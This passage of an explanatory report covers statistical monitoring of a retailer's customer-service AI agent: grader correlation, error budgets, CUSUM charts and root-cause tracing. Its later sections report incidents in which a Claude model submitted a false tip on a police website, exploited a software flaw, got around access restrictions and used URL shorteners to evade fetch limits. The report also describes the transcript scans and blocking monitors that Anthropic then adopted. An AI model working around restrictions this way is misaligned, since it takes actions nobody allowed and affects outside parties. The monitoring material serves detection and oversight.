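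With three signals, the retailer would get no warning of this, because fitting the model uses all seven numbers and leaves none to test the assumption. The model also allows only two categories. *AGORA* (2026) points out that if quality varies by degree, the Dawid–Skene model is misspecified, and more data only bring its estimates closer to the best fit that two categories allow.

### How far graders share mistakes

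Kohli measured how much language-model graders overlap. Nine models from seven companies judged 1,000 pairs of sentences, deciding for each pair whether one followed from the other, contradicted it or neither. The majority view of 100 people served as the correct answer. If the average correlation between the models' errors is φ, the number of independent votes that k models are worth is:

k ÷ (1 + (k − 1)·φ) = 9 ÷ (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.2

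All nine models gave the same answer on 319 pairs, and that answer was wrong 9.1% of the time. If the models had made their errors independently, the rate would have been about 0.02%. Choosing models from different companies didn't help much, since the three most closely correlated pairs of models each combined models from different companies.

The Dawid–Skene model did slightly worse than a simple majority vote on this task (70.7% against 72.0%) and slightly better on another (89.5% against 88.7%). Neither task involved agents, and the models are more than a year old, so the figures may not hold for current agents.

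Measures of disagreement can't reveal these shared mistakes. *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (2026) notes that one common measure, the entropy of the votes, is zero whenever the panel is unanimous, even if all its members are wrong.

*FUSE* (2026) offers some evidence that researchers can work around the problem. It reports that independence fails for language-model graders in practice, and adjusts for this. It used no labels but competed well with methods that did, on tests ranging from standard exam questions to very difficult ones. But it needs several answers to each question, and the retailer has only one draft per email.

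The retailer can reduce the overlap by choosing signals that depend on different evidence. A check against the original invoice and a grader that reads the draft will probably share fewer mistakes than two graders that read the same draft. Even then, some failures, such as the $60 refund in the bowl task, may not show up in any signal.

The retailer can use the reviews of tasks without warnings to test the model. If a latent-class model predicts 50 failures among the 8,500 and the reviewers' sample suggests 200, the signals probably miss some of the same failures. The sample is small, so the retailer should combine several weeks of reviews before relying on the comparison. Rao and colleagues list as an open question how much human checking automated monitoring needs.

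### Single health scores

Managers often want one number instead of a table of estimates. A health score, which is a weighted average of several measures, gives them one. It is easy to follow from week to week, and to set the weights, a company has to decide how much it cares about speed compared with accuracy. Liu's score in *ADE-PRF* combines 20 signals and also lets an engineer trace a drop back to the signals behind it.

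The trouble is that a weighted average lets good results on easy work make up for serious harm elsewhere. Suppose the retailer gets 5,000 extra "where is my parcel?" emails after a sale, and the agent answers them all quickly and correctly. In the same week, a new fault makes it include another customer's address in 50 of its other replies:

| Measure | Weight | Ordinary week | Week after the sale |
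|---|---|---|---|
| Successful tasks | 50% | 92.0% | 94.3% |
| Drafts ready within 30 seconds | 30% | 90.0% | 93.3% |
| Replies that reveal no one else's details | 20% | 100.0% | 99.7% |
| Health score | | 93.0 | 95.1 |

The score rises by two points in a week when the agent exposes 50 people's addresses. To stop the score from rising, the retailer would have to give privacy about 89% of the weight, and everything else would then have very little effect on the score.

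Liu designed the *ADE-PRF* score to move sharply only when several signals worsen together, which reduces false alarms. This is a drawback for detecting rare, serious failures, which may affect only one signal. Liu's weights also adapt to conditions, so the score could presumably change even when the agent hasn't.

A company could instead put a monetary value on each failure, and *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* recommends weighing how often a failure occurs against its cost. This works well for refunds but is harder for a leaked address, which might cause no harm or might put someone in danger.

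The retailer would do better to keep a few separate measures, each with its own limit:

| Severity | Example | How to measure it | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | An unanswered question | Random human review | 10% of tasks |
| Serious | A refund wrong by more than $20 | Comparison with the invoice | 1% of the refunds checked |
| Grave | Another customer's details in a reply | Automatic check of every draft | No cases |

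Good results in one row can't offset a breach in another. The limits are still a matter of judgement, and the retailer should set them before it sees the week's figures. It should also compare each limit with the full range around the estimate. If the estimate for minor failures is 8%, give or take 2.3 points, the range reaches 10.3%, so the true rate may be above the 10% limit.

Serious failures need a check on every task because sampling will usually miss them. If five of the week's 10,000 replies contain someone else's address, a random sample of 320 has only a 15% chance of including one. A program can compare each name and address in a draft with the customer's own record. It will raise some false alarms, such as when a customer sends a gift to a friend, but a person can check the flagged drafts before they are sent.

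## Detecting a decline and finding its cause

The retailer's weekly estimate shows roughly how many tasks failed, but the retailer also has to notice quickly when the agent gets worse and find out why. Wang and colleagues divide maintaining agents into monitoring, anomaly detection, locating the root cause and resolution. They describe current practice as fragmented and mostly reactive.

### Objectives and error budgets

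A service-level objective is a target for one measure over a fixed period. The retailer might set a target that no more than 10% of tasks fail in each four-week period. Over 40,000 tasks, that allows 4,000 failures, which engineers call the error budget. At its usual 8% failure rate, the agent fails 3,200 tasks and stays within the budget.

The budget helps a team decide how much risk to take. A team with 800 failures left can try a new model, but if only 50 are left, it should probably postpone the trial and fix known faults first.

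An error budget detects change poorly, though. If a model update raises the failure rate to 11% halfway through the period, failures total 800 + 800 + 1,100 + 1,100 = 3,800. The retailer meets its objective even though the agent now fails over a third more often. A team can get an earlier warning from the burn rate, which is the current failure rate divided by the allowed one. Here it rises from 0.8 to 1.1, and any rate above 1 will exhaust a full budget if it lasts the whole period.

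Because the retailer has only estimates, it needs a third verdict, "not yet known", besides "met" and "missed". Averaging four weekly estimates halves their margin of error to about 1.15 points, which is still too wide to give a definite verdict on an average of 9.5%. Reopened tickets and reversed refunds may also change the figure weeks later. The retailer can use fast signals, such as edits, to raise alarms and wait for slower ones before deciding whether it met the objective.

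### The first day after a model update

If reviewers grade 100 random tasks a day, they expect to find eight failures on an ordinary day. The standard error, the typical size of chance variation, is √(0.08 × 0.92 ÷ 100) = 2.7 percentage points. If the same update is installed on a Monday, the rise from 8% to 11% is only 1.1 standard errors on the first day. Even without a decline, reviewers would find 11 or more failures about one day in six.

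Staff handle all of the day's 1,430 or so drafts. As before, they make a corrective edit in 50% of failed drafts and 3% of sound ones:

Before: 0.50 × 8% + 0.03 × 92% = 6.76%, or 97 drafts a day

After: 0.50 × 11% + 0.03 × 89% = 8.17%, or 117 drafts a day

The standard error is now √(0.0676 × 0.9324 ÷ 1,430) = 0.66 points, so the rise of 1.41 points is 2.1 standard errors.

In general, for a signal with detection rate d and false-alarm rate a, which flags a share r of n tasks, a change of Δf in the failure rate produces this many standard errors:

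z = (d − a) × Δf × √n ÷ √(r(1 − r))

Corrective edits register less than half of the change (d − a = 0.47), but they cover 14 times as many tasks as reviews do, so their noise is almost four times smaller. To get an equally strong warning from reviews, the retailer would have to grade about 370 tasks a day, which would take 31 hours.

Some signals are too weak to detect a decline, even with wide coverage. For example, if staff give a thumbs-down to 5% of failures and to no sound drafts, the formula gives only 0.9 standard errors.

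### Control charts and sequential tests

Chance would produce a rise of 2.1 standard errors six or seven times a year, so one such rise is too small to justify an alarm. A control chart, which Walter Shewhart devised for factories in the 1920s, usually sets its limits three standard errors from the normal level. For corrective edits, the upper limit is 97 + 3 × 9.5, or about 125 drafts a day. The new average is 117, so the count passes the limit on about one day in five.

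A cumulative sum chart, or CUSUM, is better at detecting a small change that lasts, because it adds up the daily excesses:

Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + xₜ − 107)

Here xₜ is the day's count, and 107 is halfway between 97 and 117. On most ordinary days the count is below 107, so the total stays near zero. The retailer might raise an alarm when the total passes 25:

| Day | Drafts with a corrective edit | Count minus 107 | Running total |
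|---|---|---|---|
| Sunday | 99 | −8 | 0 |
| Monday (update) | 118 | +11 | 11 |
| Tuesday | 109 | +2 | 13 |
| Wednesday | 121 | +14 | 27 |

The alarm comes on Wednesday, although no single day reached 125. The next table gives the approximate average wait for each method, with limits that produce a false alarm about once a year or less:

| Method | 100 random reviews a day | Corrective edits on all tasks |
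|---|---|---|
| Control chart | Three weeks | Five days |
| CUSUM | Nine days | Three days |

The update causes about 43 extra failures a day, so the difference between three weeks and three days is nearly 800 failures.

When the retailer knows the date of a change, it can watch the results with a sequential test, which allows for repeated looks at the data. An engineer who instead runs an ordinary statistical test, which allows for only one look, on each day's new data, with a 5% chance of a false alarm each time, has a 51% chance of at least one false alarm within two weeks. Abraham Wald's sequential test from the 1940s keeps a running ratio of how likely the data would be at an 11% failure rate to how likely they would be at 8%. Each draft with a corrective edit multiplies the ratio by 0.0817 ÷ 0.0676 = 1.21, and each draft without one multiplies it by 0.9183 ÷ 0.9324 = 0.985.

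A day with 117 such edits multiplies the ratio by about 9, and three such days multiply it by about 650. If the retailer raises an alarm when the ratio reaches 100, the chance of a false alarm is at most 1%, however long it monitors the ratio.

These figures assume that only chance makes one day differ from another. Real workloads also change with weekends, sales and holidays. If the count normally varies by 14 a day instead of 9.5, the first day's rise is only 1.4 standard errors. The retailer should set its limits from its own past data and compare each day with the same weekday in earlier weeks.

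### When the editors change

A new team of editors could set off the same alarm without any change in the agent:

| What happens | Failure rate | Failed drafts corrected | Sound drafts corrected | Corrected drafts a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing changes | 8% | 50% | 3% | 97 |
| The agent gets worse | 11% | 50% | 3% | 117 |
| A new team fixes more trivial slips | 8% | 50% | 4.5% | 116 |
| A new team catches more failures | 8% | 68% | 3% | 117 |
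| The agent gets worse while tired staff catch less | 11% | 37% | 3% | 96 |

When a team catches 68% of failures, fewer mistakes reach customers, but the chart of caught failures looks the same as it does when the agent gets worse. When staff are too tired to catch failures, the alarm never goes off.

Random reviews don't depend on who edits the drafts, so the retailer can use them to check the alarm. Grading 500 tasks takes 42 hours, and a rise from 8% to 11% in a sample that size would be 2.5 standard errors. The retailer can save time by first checking the experienced editors' figures. If their correction rate also rose on Monday, the newcomers can't be the whole explanation.

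### Patterns across the layers

Once the retailer believes that something has changed, it can narrow the search by looking at which signals moved and which didn't:

| Pattern | Likely causes | Next record to inspect |
|---|---|---|
| Normal latency, rising corrective edits | New model or instructions, wrong data from a tool, new editors | Random reviews, split by model version and editor |
| Rising retries, steady outcomes | Unreliable provider or tool, with retries hiding the fault | First-attempt success rate for each service |
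| Good ratings, reversed refunds | Overpayment that pleases customers | Payments compared with invoices |
| Fewer steps, more reopened tickets | The agent skips a check, or gets different kinds of email | Share of refund proposals that follow a policy search, by type of email |
| Falling edits, more failures in reviews | Rushed staff, or more convincing errors | Time between opening and sending a draft |
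| Rising cost, steady outcomes | Loops, longer threads, a change in how the software counts tokens | Tokens per model call, by software version |
| Every measure worsens at once | An outage, or a surge of difficult emails | Queue length and mix of emails |
| Fewer errors, fewer traces | Lost telemetry | Traces compared with emails received |

Each pattern has several possible causes, so the right-hand column is only a place to start. For instance, in a system with several agents, redundant messages between them may also raise cost while outcomes stay steady. Wang and colleagues call this fault a message storm.

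Where a fault appears can also mislead engineers about its cause. Liu describes declines that start in one part of a multi-agent system and surface days later in another. Engineers restart services or clear caches, which removes the symptom, but the decline soon begins again. The retailer should log these quick fixes along with its software releases. Otherwise the improvement after a restart can look like a recovery, and the engineer who investigates the next decline won't know about the first.

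### Tracing the rise to its cause

The model update, the new editors' first day and a new release of the order service all fell on the same Monday, so any of them could have caused the decline. To test whether the model is responsible, the retailer begins on Thursday to assign each new email at random to the old or the new model, without telling staff which one wrote the draft. If the new model is at fault, this also halves the damage while the engineers investigate.

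After a week, staff have corrected 338 of the old model's 5,000 drafts and 408 of the new model's, a gap of 2.7 standard errors. Both models had the same editors and order service, so neither can explain the gap alone. The fault must involve the new model, although it might arise only in combination with something else.

The extra corrections mostly change the order number, so the engineers compare customers who have one order with customers who have several. Reviewers would find approximately these failure rates if they graded enough drafts:

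| Customers | Share of tasks | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|---|
| With one order | 75% | 8% | 8% |
| With several orders | 25% | 8% | 20% |
| All | 100% | 8% | 11% |

A fault concentrated in one group is easier to confirm once someone knows which group to test. With 100 drafts from each model, the 12-point gap among customers with several orders is about 2.5 standard errors, while the three-point gap among all customers is 0.7.

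An engineer who compares 40 groups, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, should expect two to look different by luck. A suspicious group therefore needs a second test on new emails. Defining groups by facts that were true before the agent started, such as the number of orders, is also safer. If the new model uses the order search mainly for difficult emails, comparing only the tasks that used it would make the new model look worse than it is.

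The engineers then compare the tool calls. The order search succeeded every time for both models and took equally long. But for customers with several orders, it typically returned one order to the old model and five to the new one. The old model wrote dates as "2026-11-02", and the new one writes "2 November 2026". The search can't parse the second format, so it ignores the date without returning an error, much as the commercial service that Ye and Dang tested ignored a badly written size filter. The agent must then choose among the five orders and sometimes picks the wrong one. Content logging is off by default in Claude Code, so a retailer that kept the default settings would have to turn it on and wait for new cases before making this comparison.

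This explanation is only plausible so far, so the engineers test it by running 200 of the affected emails through the new model again, with a small program that converts the dates. If about 16 drafts fail (8%), they have found the cause. If about 40 still fail (20%), the date format is harmless and they must keep looking.

Going back to the old model would solve the problem until the next update. A better fix is to make the order search reject any date it can't read, so the agent gets an error and can try again. The retailer should also keep some of the 200 emails as a test for future models.

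### Too many alerts

With 40 measures that each give a false alarm one day in a hundred, the retailer would receive about 146 false alerts a year. If four real declines that year cause one alert each, fewer than 3% of all alerts are real. People who receive mostly false alerts tend to stop reading them carefully, as users do with permission prompts.

The retailer can group alerts that probably share a cause, and reserve urgent messages for problems that need action within the hour. Other alerts can go into a daily list. If an alert has led to no action for several months, someone should change its threshold or remove it.

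Trying to reduce the number of alerts can distract from making accurate forecasts. About three-quarters of the health forecasts in Liu's study were too optimistic. Liu defends this as a deliberate choice that avoids "undue operational anxiety", and notes that more neutral forecasts would produce more red alerts on the dashboard. To compensate, Liu added a second forecasting method with almost no bias. An operator would do better to start with accurate forecasts and then decide which ones should trigger an alert.

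### Events too rare for a rate

Charts of rates don't help with an event that matters the first time it happens. The retailer could handle 300,000 tasks over 30 weeks without a single case and still have a true rate of one in 100,000. Seeing no cases also means little unless the retailer is sure it would have noticed one.

An incident at Anthropic shows how long a single event can go unreported. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that on 18 July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5 was inventing example tasks for randomly chosen web pages and carrying them out. On a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders, it filled in the tip form. According to Prokerala's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026), the tip read "I may have information regarding this case", and the model left the name and contact fields blank. Completing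 the form may well have counted as success in the test.

CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026) reports that Anthropic told the police about the tip on 7 October. The police had not known about it until then. They found it in the website's records, marked as spam and never forwarded to them. The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026) reports that they criticised the company for taking two months to report it. Counting from 18 July, the delay was 81 days, which includes both the time Anthropic needed to find the tip and the time it then took to tell anyone.

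Faults in the service itself get attention much sooner. Anthropic's *Elevated errors on Claude Haiku 4.5* (2026) describes an ordinary fault that affected the same model in February. The company posted its first notice at 14:06, identified the problem by 14:54 and declared it resolved at 15:59. Error codes reveal such a fault at once, but someone has to read a transcript to recognise a false tip.

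Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published on 9 October, sorts what the company found into four categories:

- Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server.
- It submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have.
- It worked around a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee.
- It used URL shorteners to get around limits in its tool for fetching web pages.

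Anthropic attributes most of these actions to "persistence", meaning that when Claude can't complete a task, it works around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic judged the real-world impact minimal and notified the government agencies involved.

Most of the cases came from a transcript review that began in July, according to *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds* (Rijo, 2026). The reviewers first looked for the most severe incidents in cybersecurity tests, where internet access should have been off, and later searched other tests for milder cases. That order was sensible, but it meant that a false tip from an ordinary web test could go unreviewed for a long time. Rijo also points out that Anthropic doesn't give the number of incidents, the number of transcripts or the share of runs affected, so outsiders can't calculate how common the behaviour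 is.

An incomplete search also delayed detection. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes an earlier scan of about 141,000 transcripts from cybersecurity tests, which found three cases of unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. A fourth case, from January, was in a set of transcripts that the company had mistakenly left out of the scan. It noticed the omission seven months later, in August, while gathering transcripts for METR.

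Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts in two stages. The first stage selected 9.2 million with signs of internet access, such as web addresses. Claude then reviewed those and found the four known cases again, but no others as severe. This result is reassuring mainly because the scan was broad. Four known cases are too few to test its accuracy well, since a scan that detects only half of such incidents would still find all four 6% of the time.

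### Who must act

After the October findings, Anthropic cut live internet access in all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that new monitoring tools catch such behaviour reliably. It is also changing Claude's training to make the behaviour less likely. According to Rijo, the company says the new tools blocked every case in its report. This test is necessary but easy, because the developers already knew what to look for.

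Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes another automatic check, which detects when a model tries to escape a test environment or unexpectedly gains internet access. It blocks the action before the tool call runs, ends the task and alerts a person. Blocking the action before alerting anyone is important when the action takes seconds and a person may take hours to respond. For example, OpenAI's internal alert about the Hugging Face attack came about a week after the attack peaked.

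The retailer can decide in advance what its software should do and who takes over:

| Alert | Automatic action | Person who decides what happens next |
|---|---|---|
| A draft contains another customer's address | Hold the draft | Privacy officer |
| A refund exceeds the invoice | Hold the refund | Refunds manager |
| Corrective edits pass the CUSUM limit | Send half of new emails to the old model | Engineer on duty |
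| Traces stop arriving | Stop giving the agent new emails | Engineer on duty |

Each of these people needs the authority to act without calling a meeting, and a deputy for when they are away. The privacy officer also has a legal deadline. Under the GDPR, a company normally has 72 hours after becoming aware of a personal data breach to notify the regulator, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk.

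Outsiders sometimes notice a problem first. Rijo reports that the operator of da.gd, one of the URL shorteners that Claude used, contacted Anthropic. The retailer should give customers and suppliers an address for reporting problems and make one person responsible for reading the messages every day.
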